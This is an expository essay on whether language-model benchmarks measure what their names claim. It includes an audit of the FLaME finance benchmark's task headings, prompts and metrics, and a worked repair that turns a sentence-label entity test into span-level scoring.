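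Suppose a test of entity recognition uses sentence labels. Evaluators can compare its ranking of models with the rankings from a test that requires models to mark entity spans and from a sentiment test that also uses sentence labels. If its ranking correlates at 0.60 with the span test and 0.85 with the sentiment test, the score probably reflects skill at labelling sentences more than skill at recognising entities.

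In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a systematic version of this in psychology, in which researchers measure every ability with every method. Existing benchmarks don't cover every such combination, so Desai and colleagues used statistics to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared score format each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The benchmarks tested reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and the three formats were multiple choice, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers scored by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they only distinguished scoring by a language model from everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

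They also devised a test for a single suspicious benchmark. It takes the benchmark's average correlation with tests of the suspected ability, ignoring signs, and subtracts its average correlation with tests that share its label. A positive result suggests that the label is wrong. When the suspected ability was reasoning, the result for BBQ accuracy was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23. For OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the results for the three alternative abilities were between −0.62 and −0.52, so that label fits. The researchers published their models' scores, so the designer of a new benchmark can run the test at fairly low cost by evaluating some of the same models.

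Benchmark scores can correlate for reasons other than a shared format. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found that MMLU's history questions ranked models more like MMLU's chemistry questions than like another history benchmark. The shared format is one possible reason. Another is that a model whose training data included some MMLU questions probably saw others too.

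Wu and colleagues tried to remove such effects with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For each benchmark, they searched ordinary text for words whose perplexity across the models predicted the models' scores, and compared benchmarks by these words. In these comparisons, sharing a format or a benchmark family no longer made a significant difference. The method is promising, but it picks a few words from about 8.5 billion using only 32 models, so some could fit by chance. The researchers did check that the results carried over to models they had left out.

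Benchmark scores usually correlate only slightly more within a category than between categories, which leaves a thin margin for discriminant validity. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) says reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with abilities that are distinct in theory, such as social intelligence. That is probably too strict for language models, because larger models tend to be better at both.

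### Separating abilities from model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tackles this problem with a statistical model of the scores. It builds on factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test results. Each score x is a weighted sum of a few unobserved capabilities f, plus an error e that belongs to that test alone:

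x = Lf + e

The weights L show how much each test depends on each capability. Kearns adds a second equation, in which each capability depends partly on the model's size:

f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size, and u is whatever size doesn't explain. Before fitting the model, Kearns also transforms each raw score s into log((s − c)/(1 − s)), up to scaling, where c is the chance level. This accounts for scores tending to rise slowly near chance, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%.

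The data were the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant capability, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common and rose with model size. With both changes, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns links the first mainly to counting and simple parsing, the second to things like sarcasm and common sense, and the third to keeping track of several steps.

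Kearns's results don't quite support the conclusion that the dominant capability was really a stand-in for size. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. So the transformation alone apparently broke up the dominant capability. Including size improved the measures that reward a simple explanation, but made the raw fit slightly worse.

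Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, fitting on the weakest 80% of its scores and predicting the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that doesn't account for test-specific error. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task, in which the model uses a timeline of someone's day to work out when they could have done another activity.

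The main limitation for detecting a mismatch is that all 19 tasks were multiple choice. The error term can absorb a quirk of one task, but skill at choosing among options would affect all 19 and so look like part of a capability. Kearns acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended answers. Separating format from ability would require testing each ability in several formats.

Agreement between tests can't reveal an error they all share. If every existing summarisation benchmark had models judge summaries, the benchmarks' rankings might agree closely, and a new benchmark that had models write summaries would look mislabelled.

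## The audit applied to a finance benchmark, FLaME

FLaME is a benchmark for language models in finance. Its designers set out to correct the way earlier finance benchmarks defined their tasks, and they published most of what an auditor needs. Glenn Matlin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described it in June 2025 in *Finance Language Model Evaluation (FLaME)*. They tested 23 models, the newest from early 2025, on 20 datasets under six headings: information retrieval, sentiment analysis, causal analysis, text classification, question answering and summarisation. (One passage lists toxicity detection in place of causal analysis, but no dataset tests it.)

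Matlin and colleagues write that "nonstandard task definitions" were common in earlier finance suites and that their own categories keep to established terminology. They don't give an example of a nonstandard definition. Their detailed criticism of other suites, in an appendix, is about coverage, metrics, software and openness.

### The charges against earlier suites

The early finance suites FLUE (2022) and FLARE (2023) often used a single metric per task, had no standardised pipeline and neglected areas such as numerical question answering, according to Matlin and colleagues.

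The charge about metrics is wrong for at least part of FLARE. *PIXIU* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, lists F1 and accuracy for sentiment analysis. For predicting stock movements, it lists accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. FLaME itself reports only accuracy for its three question-answering datasets.

The charge about the pipeline doesn't fit FLARE well either. *Efficient Continual Pre-training for Building Domain Specific Large Language Models* (2023) describes FLARE as an extension of EleutherAI's harness and reuses FLARE's prompts, data splits and metrics to test other models. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* notes that FLARE's designers also matched the size and distribution of BloombergGPT's unreleased test sets to make comparison easier.

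Matlin and colleagues have a better case on coverage, since they count 20 language datasets in FLaME and 9 in FLARE. But *UCFE* (2024) lists question answering and stock prediction among FLARE's five tasks, and FLaME leaves out stock prediction.

Matlin and colleagues also rejected the entity dataset used in FLUE, arguing that its four entity types are too few and give a skewed distribution, but their replacement, FiNER-ORD, has only three types. The FLUE dataset's small size would have been a better reason, since it consists of eight loan agreements, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models in Finance (FinLLMs)* (2024).

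FLaME's harshest criticism is of FinBen, a 2024 suite of 36 datasets. FLaME says that FinBen doesn't address multi-metric scoring, doesn't acknowledge that it is incomplete and has no public leaderboard. Yet *FinBen* scores summaries with ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore, while FLaME uses only BERTScore. Its paragraph on limitations mentions small datasets and the restriction to English texts and American markets. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* credits FinBen with an open leaderboard, but this description is from May 2026 and doesn't show when the leaderboard began.

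Two other criticisms of FinBen are better supported. Unlike FLaME, it doesn't set out criteria for choosing datasets, and it relies heavily on simple rules to match answers. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports, FinBen reports an exact-match accuracy of 0.00 for Llama 3 8B. FLaME, which uses a language model as a judge, reports 0.767 for the instruction-tuned version. FinBen also reports 0.00 for Gemini on FinQA but 0.43 on ConvFinQA, a conversational extension of the same data. A model that couldn't answer any FinQA questions would be unlikely to get 43% right on ConvFinQA, so the zeros probably come from the answer matching.

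FinBen also contains a good example of the nonstandard definitions that Matlin and colleagues allege. It lists ECTSum, a set of earnings-call transcripts with bullet-point summaries, as text summarisation. But its discussion of the results describes the task as producing a sequence of sentence labels, and every model scored 0.00 on ROUGE and BERTScore. In FLaME, models write a summary of the same transcripts, which is the standard form of the task.

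### FLaME's headings and its prompts

Matlin and colleagues print the prompts for 19 of their 20 datasets. The table compares the headings with the prompts and scoring for the datasets where the task's form matters most. The last column gives the scores of DeepSeek R1, which was among the strongest models overall.

| Dataset | Heading | What the model does | Score | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
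| FiNER-ORD | Information retrieval | Labels each token as part of a person, place or organisation, or as "Other" | Macro-F1 | 0.807 |
| FinRED | Information retrieval | Chooses the relation between two supplied entities | F1 averaged over relations | 0.393 |
| REFinD | Information retrieval | The same, without the pairs that have no relation | F1 averaged over relations | 0.952 |
| FNXL | Information retrieval | Finds the numbers in a sentence and gives each an accounting tag | F1 over numbers and tags | 0.057 |
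| FinEntity | Information retrieval and sentiment analysis | Lists companies with their positions and the sentiment towards each | F1 over names and sentiments, ignoring positions | 0.587 |
| SubjECTive-QA | Sentiment analysis | Rates an existing answer for one quality, such as clarity | F1 | 0.499 |
| FinQA | Question answering | Answers a question about a supplied document | Accuracy | 0.836 |
| ConvFinQA | Question answering | Answers a follow-up question, given the previous question and its answer | Accuracy | 0.853 |
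| ECTSum | Summarisation | Writes bullet points about an earnings call | BERTScore against bullet points from Reuters | 0.759 |
| EDTSum | Summarisation | Writes a short summary of a news article | BERTScore against the headline | 0.804 |

The question-answering datasets fit their heading because the model has to produce an answer. But ConvFinQA is easier than its description as multi-turn suggests. The prompt supplies the answer to the previous question, so a model can't carry its own mistake forward from one question to the next.

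FLaME classifies SubjECTive-QA as sentiment analysis. The model rates answers given on earnings calls by how assertive, cautious, optimistic, specific, clear and relevant they are. Only optimism is plainly a matter of sentiment, so the category is a loose fit. FLaME is right not to put the dataset under question answering, despite its name, because the model only rates answers that somebody else gave.

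### Information retrieval without any retrieval

Matlin and colleagues define information retrieval as locating relevant text or documents in large collections, typically by ranking passages. This is the usual meaning, but none of the five datasets under that heading tests retrieval. In each, the model receives a short text and labels or extracts something in it. FinBen puts FiNER-ORD, FinRED and FNXL under information extraction, the established name for such tasks.

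FLaME did have a dataset that could have tested retrieval. The second part of FiQA, a collection of financial opinions and questions, asks systems to rank relevant documents or generate answers. The cost table lists about 18 dollars for running this part with DeepSeek R1, but the results tables cover only the first part, on sentiment. A bank that used FLaME's information retrieval scores to choose a model for searching company filings would therefore have no evidence of how well the model searches.

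The scores under this heading also vary widely. DeepSeek R1's range from 0.057 to 0.952, and their average, 0.56, is not close to most of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly higher average, 0.57, although DeepSeek R1 beats it on three of the five datasets.

DeepSeek R1's highest score is on REFinD, where the task is to classify the relation between two marked entities. The task leaves out unrelated pairs, so it also doesn't test whether the model can tell if two entities are related.

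The prompt also narrows the choice by grouping 21 relations by the types of the two entities. For a person and a job title, the only relation listed is "title", and for a person and a government agency it is "member_of". The other six combinations have two to four options each. If all eight combinations were equally common, a model that recognised the types and guessed would be right half the time. The real frequencies surely differ, but 0.952 is clearly less impressive than it would be with 21 equally plausible options.

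FinRED also supplies the entities, but its prompt gives the relations as one unsorted list. The best score was only 0.439, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so supplying the entities doesn't make every relation test easy. A reader can't predict the difficulty from either the heading or the form. FinBen reports an F1 of 0.02 for GPT-4 on the same dataset, while FLaME reports 0.399 for GPT-4o. The supplied entities may explain part of that gap, but the models and the scoring also differ.

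FNXL is closer to real extraction, since the model has to find the numbers itself. It then has to give each one the right accounting tag from the 2,794 in the dataset, which the prompt doesn't list. A model that interprets a figure correctly still fails if it can't recall the official tag. Label definitions helped greatly on the similar dataset that Goyal and colleagues used, so the 0.057 score may largely reflect missing information about the tags.

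DeepSeek R1 also returned too many numbers. Its recall on FNXL was 0.082 and its precision 0.044, and dividing recall by precision gives about 1.9 predictions per gold item. The prompt's instructions are to include every number and to label those without a suitable tag "other", so some of the surplus may come from following them.

Even "F1" has several meanings within this group. For FiNER-ORD, it is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. For FNXL, the program adds up the correct and incorrect numbers over the whole test before computing F1. For FinRED and REFinD, the reported recall equals the accuracy for every model, which suggests an average weighted by how often each relation occurs.

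### Tokens or entities in FiNER-ORD

FiNER-ORD is a standard dataset for named entity recognition, made up of financial news in which annotators marked the entities. FLaME gives the model a sentence already split into tokens and has it label each one, with the usual B and I endings for tokens that begin or continue an entity, so the model still does the full task.

FLaME doesn't specify whether it scored tokens or entities, but its results suggest tokens. It reports an accuracy of 0.944 for DeepSeek R1 alongside an F1 of 0.807. Accuracy requires counting correct negatives, which is easy for tokens labelled "Other" but has no obvious equivalent for whole entities. The F1 probably uses the same token labels. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here, since DBRX reached 0.802 with an F1 of only 0.489.

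The README for the code, gtfintechlab's *FLaME (Financial Language Model Evaluation)*, doesn't define the metric either. But it describes scoring as a separate step that runs on saved answers, so anyone with those answers could rescore them by entity without rerunning the models.

In finance, *Zero is Not Hero Yet* (2023) had already treated entity recognition as token classification. It found that token labels were harder to recover from generated text than sentence labels. ChatGPT's F1 was 0.85, but about 18% of samples had missing labels.

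Other work on FiNER-ORD uses entity-level scores. *Financial Named Entity Recognition* (2025) calculates F1 for each of the three entity types and weights the results by how common the types are. FinBen reports an entity F1 of 0.77 for GPT-4, almost the same as FLaME's 0.766 for GPT-4o. If FLaME scored tokens, the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

### Headlines as reference summaries

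EDTSum came from FinBen, which paired 2,000 news articles with their headlines and treated the headlines as the correct summaries. FLaME kept this arrangement and states it openly. The model does write a summary, so the form is standard, but a headline is a weak reference because it has to be short and attract readers, and it can leave out most of what a summary should contain.

All 23 models scored between 0.804 and 0.818, and DeepSeek R1 came last. BERTScore includes a precision score, which falls when a summary contains material with no close match in the reference, and a recall score, which falls when the summary misses something in the reference. Every model had higher recall than precision. DeepSeek R1's recall was 0.843, slightly above the 0.841 of the top model, Jamba 1.5 Large, but its precision was 0.770, compared with Jamba's 0.799. DeepSeek R1 seems to have come last because it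 added details that weren't in the headline, which may have made its summaries more useful.

Matlin and colleagues suggest that the high scores on both summarisation datasets show that summarisation is easier than other tasks. BERTScore's narrow range is a simpler explanation. Its values also depend on the setup. For Llama 3 8B on EDTSum, FinBen reports 0.60 and FLaME reports 0.811.

### Two results that need a simple baseline

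The task in FLaME's causal classification test is to decide whether a passage of financial news contains a cause and its effect. Only 2,136 of the dataset's 29,444 passages do. If the test portion has a similar balance, a program that always answers "no" would be right about 93% of the time.

The best of the 23 models, QwQ-32B-Preview, had an accuracy of 0.465, and GPT-4o had 0.235. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would get about 0.50. When every model does worse than that, the most likely cause is a fault in the prompt, the answer extraction or the scoring. Matlin and colleagues instead take the low scores as a sign of weak causal reasoning. FinBen reports an F1 of 0.81 for GPT-4 on data from the same source, which makes that explanation even less plausible.

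In FinBench, which FLaME lists under text classification, models label loan applicants as high or low risk. Jamba 1.5 Mini had the highest F1, 0.898, compared with 0.524 for GPT-4o and 0.419 for DeepSeek R1. Matlin and colleagues call this unexpected, but if most applicants are low risk, a model could get the top score by labeling almost everyone low risk.

In FinBen's results on a dataset about company bankruptcies, Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 0.92 but an MCC of 0.00, so its answers didn't help to tell failing companies from healthy ones. Reporting MCC for FinBench would show whether Jamba 1.5 Mini did any better.

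### Which departures change a comparison

Ignoring positions in FinEntity is mostly harmless. Zhan and colleagues found that models are bad at counting characters, and a user who wants to know how the news portrays a company seldom needs to know where its name starts in the text. Asking for the positions may still have lowered scores by making the output format more complicated. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.005 on FinEntity and 0.685 on FiNER-ORD, and a model that can recognise organisations in one dataset is unlikely to miss nearly all of them in another.

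Using a language model to judge the answers to numerical questions is also a reasonable change, since "34.8%" and "34.81%" may both be acceptable. FLaME's judge is small, but Chandak and colleagues found that even a small model grades well when it has the correct answer. The grading rule is less clear than it should be. Matlin and colleagues write that they ignore minor decimal differences, but their error analysis lists this same pair as an example of an answer marked wrong.

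The heading "information retrieval" misleads anyone who averages scores across the five datasets or uses the heading to decide what a model is good for, though it does no harm to someone who compares two models on REFinD alone and knows what REFinD tests.

Leaving out unrelated pairs is harmless when every model is tested the same way, but it rules out a direct comparison with REFinD results that include those pairs, because the systems tested there could lose points by finding relations where there were none. Token scoring on FiNER-ORD would cause a similar problem in a comparison between FLaME and FinBen. Using headlines as reference summaries is a problem even within FLaME, because a more informative summary can score lower than a less informative one.

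Matlin and colleagues themselves disclose the missing pairs, the ignored positions and the headline references. They also published their prompts and full results, without which most of the other problems would not be visible. Causal classification is the only dataset without a printed prompt, so a reader of the paper can't tell what went wrong there.

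## How to repair a mismatch

A designer who finds a mismatch can change the test's name, how they report its score, or the test itself. The table lists five repairs, from the least work to the most.

| Repair | Work involved | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the test after what it asks | Editing the leaderboard and the paper | Readers know what the score measures | The averages, and older tables with the old name |
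| Report it under a separate heading, outside the average | Recalculating averages from existing scores | The task's average no longer includes a different task | Perhaps no test of the named task at all |
| Restore the standard output and metric | A new prompt and scoring program, and usually new model runs | The items now test the named task | A selection of items that suited the old form |
| Rebuild the items from the source annotations | Access to the source data, plus all of the above | The selection of items as well | Old scores that no longer compare with new ones |
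| Run both forms and publish how the scores relate | Running a range of models twice | Readers can judge what the old scores are worth | Doubt about models unlike those tested |

Renaming is often enough. FLaME's "information retrieval" heading, for example, could simply become "information extraction".

Removing a test from an average changes the average most when the test's scores are much higher or lower than the others. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that involve arguments, averages F1 scores for four skills with BERTScore for a fifth, writing arguments. Without worked examples, DeepSeek-R1 7B scored between 0.226 and 0.383 on the four skills and 0.789 on writing. Its published average of 0.407 would fall to 0.311 without the writing tasks.

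Restoring the standard metric can take little work if the designer kept the models' answers, as with FLaME's saved token labels. For multiple-choice questions with one short answer, the designer can drop the options and grade by answer matching.

### A worked repair

Suppose a leaderboard includes this invented item under "named entity recognition":

> Norfield Council sued Denby Water over a leak. Denby Water denies any fault.

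The model is prompted to identify which type of name the text contains: person, place, organisation or none. The gold answer is "organisation", and the metric is accuracy.

The quick repair is to rename the test "entity-type classification of short texts" and remove it from the extraction average. The old scores stay valid under the new name. But there is still no score for how well a model finds companies in the news.

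The designer rebuilds the test from the source data, where annotators marked three spans. Character positions start at zero, and each span's end is the position just after its last character.

| Name | Start | End | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfield Council | 0 | 16 | Organisation |
| Denby Water | 22 | 33 | Organisation |
| Denby Water | 47 | 58 | Organisation |

The designer should also restore any texts that the old format excluded. One label can't describe a text that mentions both a person and a company, so the original designer may have dropped such texts, as Rybak and colleagues did for KLEJ. If each text in the rebuilt test still contained only one type of name, a model could classify one name correctly and get the others in that text right by repeating its answer.

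The new prompt could read:

> Copy the text exactly, but put tags around every name of a person, place or organisation, as in `<person>Ann Lee</person>`. Tag the whole name every time it occurs. If there are no names, copy the text unchanged.

It should also define the three types in the words of the annotators' guidelines. Otherwise a model has to guess whether a council counts as an organisation or a place.

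Next, a program called a parser turns the model's answer into spans. It reads the answer from left to right, removes the tags, and records the number of characters of ordinary text before each tag as a start or end position. It then compares the remaining text with the original, and rejects the answer if they differ or if a tag is unknown or never closed.

Suppose the model returns this:

`<organisation>Norfield Council</organisation> sued <organisation>Denby</organisation> Water over a leak. <organisation>Denby Water</organisation> denies any fault.`

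The parser finds spans at 0–16, 22–27 and 47–58. The second is wrong because it leaves out "Water", so two of the model's three spans are correct and it has found two of the three gold spans. For a whole test, the program adds up the counts from all the texts and then computes

F1 = 2C / (G + M)

where C is the number of correct spans, G the number of gold spans and M the number the model returned. This gives the same result as the formula with precision and recall. Here it is 4/6, or 0.67. A model that made the same mistake on the old item would still have scored 100%, because "organisation" is the right label either way.

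A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring invalid answers. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of clinical texts, treats an invalid answer to an extraction task as empty, so the model is scored as having missed everything in that text. In classification tasks, it replaces an invalid answer with a random label. The extraction rule is reasonable, but when a text contains no names, an empty answer is correct and a garbled answer goes unpenalized. The designer should therefore publish the share of invalid answers next to the F1 score, and *BRIDGE* includes such figures.

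Before running any models, the designer can test the scoring code with two made-up answers. The original text with all the gold tags should score 1.0, and the same text without tags should score 0. An error of one character in the tag positions would show up immediately.

The last step is to run a range of models on both forms, publish both sets of scores and compare the rankings. Reading the labels off the new spans can't replace running the old prompt, because a model may do better or worse when it only has to name a type. Perełkiewicz and colleagues have already done much of this for klej-ner.

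### When the source can't support a rebuild

An entity test can't be rebuilt from existing labels if nobody marked where the names occur. *Reuters-21578, Distribution 1.0*, the documentation for a well-known collection of news stories, lists sets of categories for organisations, people and places. These categories apply to whole stories, so they could support a good test of document classification, but they don't record where a name occurs. Searching the stories for the category names wouldn't be enough, because a story about a country may mention only its capital, and stories also contain names that have no category. A proper entity test from this collection would need new annotation.

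In a yes-or-no test like dyk, the model judges whether a supplied answer is right. If an item's gold label is "yes", the designer can remove the correct answer from the prompt and use it for grading. If the label is "no", the supplied answer is wrong, and someone has to write a correct answer unless the same question appears elsewhere with one.

Sometimes the annotations exist but no longer match the items, for instance because someone cleaned up the text or shuffled the sentences and discarded their identifiers. A program can often realign the sentences by their wording. If the licence forbids publishing the source text, the designer may be able to release the positions and a script for people who have their own copy.

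### Benchmarks that describe their tasks well

Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues (2023) avoided a mismatch in *Beyond Good Intentions* by explaining in a few sentences how their task differed from traditional named entity recognition. To chart which tasks and methods appear in language-processing research with a social purpose, they had models name the main ones from each paper's title and abstract. Traditional named entity recognition extracts every span, but they needed each term only once per paper and also accepted a term in the model's own words if the abstract had no suitable phrase.

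They changed the metrics accordingly, using exact match, word-overlap F1 and BERTScore, as in question answering. Which model came first depended on the metric. On naming tasks, SciREX, a system for extracting information from scientific papers, had the best F1, at 49.0 against 43.9 for InstructGPT, but InstructGPT had more exact matches, 19.1% against 14.7%. Neither result is comparable with an entity-level F1, and readers can tell why from their explanation.

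BRIDGE is a larger example, with 87 tasks from 59 sources in nine languages. Wu, Gu and colleagues took the task definitions mainly from the papers and annotation guidelines that came with each dataset. They print the prompts, flag the 13 tasks they designed themselves, and explain how they built those 13.

BRIDGE's treatment of a dataset on drug side effects is a good model for other designers. It lists the task of deciding whether a sentence mentions a side effect under text classification, and the task of finding each drug together with its side effect under event extraction. A less careful benchmark could have called both tasks extraction.

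The name "event extraction" is still rather loose, because BRIDGE uses it for any task that extracts medical entities with attributes or relations. One such task pairs Spanish abbreviations with their full forms, which involves no event. BRIDGE prints its definition, so readers can discover the mismatch.

The two side-effect tasks also seem to use different sentences. The extraction task has 428 test items, and the other has 2,093. Because the benchmark normally takes 10% of a large dataset for testing, the extraction task probably draws on about a fifth of the sentences, presumably those that mention a side effect. If so, it doesn't test whether a model correctly returns nothing when a sentence mentions no side effect.

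Ajjour and colleagues list the input and output of all 46 ArgBench tasks and sort them into classification, generation and segmentation. Going by the listed outputs, 30 are classification, 10 are generation and 6 are segmentation, where the model has to divide a text into labelled spans and is scored on exact spans. The prompts define terms that might be unfamiliar as the source paper did, whenever possible.

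Keeping the source's terms can also keep a misleading name. "Conclusion extraction" is a classification task in which the model receives a sentence with some context and labels it as a conclusion or not. One of the two "premise extraction" tasks works the same way. The list of inputs and outputs makes this clear, but the score for "argument mining" averages these tasks with 10 other classification tasks and only 4 segmentation tasks. USB avoids this problem by giving each of its eight summarisation tasks a separate name and metric.

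### A review of 445 benchmark articles

These examples don't show how common good descriptions are. The best evidence on that is *Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 experts then read them and kept 445.

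One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its metrics and the claims its designers made. A second expert independently coded 46 of the articles to check how consistent the answers were.

According to the review, 78.2% of the articles define what they measure. That figure is shaky, because the two experts agreed on this question for only 54% of the articles they both coded. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. A definition that one expert finds and another doesn't is unlikely to help an ordinary reader much. The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions they found contested.

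The figures on design are consistent with the pressures that lead to mismatches. Of the benchmarks, 42.6% took at least some of their items from existing benchmarks, and 40.0% used multiple choice for at least part of the test. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring method, used at least partly by 81.3%. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

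The review can't show how common task mismatches are. The experts judged that an article's claims fitted its own definition in 435 cases and didn't in 18, but they left out collections that merely repackaged older benchmarks. It was in a collection of that kind that klej-ner got its wrong name. The KLEJ paper would have passed, because Rybak and colleagues described their task accurately.

*Measuring what Matters* also offers a checklist for designers. The table applies some of its items to klej-ner as the Polish leaderboard presents it.

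| Checklist item, in short | Would it reveal the mismatch? |
|---|---|
| Define precisely what the benchmark measures | Only if someone compares the definition with the standard one |
| State which aspects are left out | Yes, because the model never finds a name |
| Explain the choice of task and metric in terms of the definition | Probably, because accuracy on sentence labels is hard to justify as a measure of finding names |
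| Compare the benchmark with others for the same ability | Yes, if one of the others uses spans |
| Explain changes to a reused dataset | No, because the leaderboard changed only the name |
| Compare results with the original benchmark | No, because the original is KLEJ, which has the same items |
| Measure the effect of the output format | No, because one label is easy to write |
| Check the quality of the items | No, because the labels can all be correct |
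| Check whether models saw the items in training | No |
| Report the uncertainty of the scores | No |

With the two items about reused data, a designer could have caught the change when Rybak and colleagues first made it, but not once another benchmark has copied the result. To catch it then, the designer would have to trace the data back to the annotated corpus. Another useful item would be "Does the field already use this name for a different task?"

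### A short task statement

Several groups have proposed standard ways to describe benchmarks. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) calls for a brief statement of the input, the expected output and any constraints. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes cards that also record how people are expected to use the output, such as whether the model's answer is the final decision.

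*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a machine-readable format. Its MMLU example specifies that an answer must be a single letter from A to D and that the metric is accuracy. Software could use such files to flag every test in a collection where the model only picks a letter. Deciding whether picking a letter suits the test's name would still require a person or another source of definitions.

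A statement for benchmark papers therefore needs to cover both the standard definition and the test. Seven fields are enough, and they are filled in here for klej-ner.

| Field | Entry for klej-ner |
|---|---|
| Name | Sentence-level entity-type classification |
| Source definition | "Named entity classification" in KLEJ (2020). The related standard task is named entity recognition, as in CoNLL-2003 |
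| Input | One Polish sentence |
| Output | One of six labels: person, place, organisation, time, geographical name, no entity |
| Metric | Accuracy |
| Departures from the standard task | No spans. Sentences with several entity types removed |
| Evidence that it can stand in for the standard task | Limited. On the same corpus, Polish RoBERTa-v2 came second of four large models on labels and last on spans |

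The last two fields matter most. If there is no evidence, the entry should be "none", which is more useful to a reader than a blank.

A benchmark's documentation can be accurate and still mislead. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025), which describes a system that writes this documentation automatically, gives the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass a fact check. Similarly, "identifies entity types in Polish text" is true of klej-ner but omits the main point. A separate field on the card for departures from the named task makes that omission harder.

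Task statements can also contain mistakes. BRIDGE describes its task on drug dosages as extracting side effects, apparently because someone copied the description of the previous task. The prompt printed below the description is for extracting dosages, so a reader can work out which is right. For this reason, papers should include an example prompt and answer with the task statement.

The format used to describe a benchmark can itself cause a mismatch. *Benchy* (2026), a language for defining benchmarks, deliberately leaves out lists of variable length for now. It suits invoices, which have one date and one total, but not named entity recognition, because a sentence can contain any number of names. A designer who used it for that task would have to ask for something else, such as the first organisation in each text, and give the test a different name.

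### What the repairs cost

The most obvious drawback is that new scores can't be compared with old ones. A team that has tracked its models on klej-ner for years would lose that history if the leaderboard replaced that test with a span test. Keeping the old test under an accurate name solves most of this, and the new test can start its own series. The designer shouldn't use a formula to convert old scores into new ones, since models with the same label accuracy can differ in how well they find spans. Reusing the original split between training and test data also helps with comparison to older research. Wu, Gu and colleagues did this wherever an official split existed.

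Grading also gets harder. A label takes one line of code to check, while spans need a parser, a rule for invalid answers and a prompt that models can follow. Results may then depend more on the prompt. In BRIDGE, 91 of 95 models scored higher overall with five worked examples than with none, and the extraction tasks were among those that benefited substantially. A small team with little computing time may reasonably decide only to rename its test.

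The third drawback is that a definition that ought to change could become fixed. If every benchmark had to follow CoNLL-2003, designers might avoid nested names or new entity types, even where users need them. The usual form of question answering has already changed once. A task statement reduces this risk if designers use it to record departures from the definition it cites and reviewers don't reject a benchmark for departing from that definition. The statement should also give the definition's date, so that later readers can tell which meaning of the name the designer had in mind.
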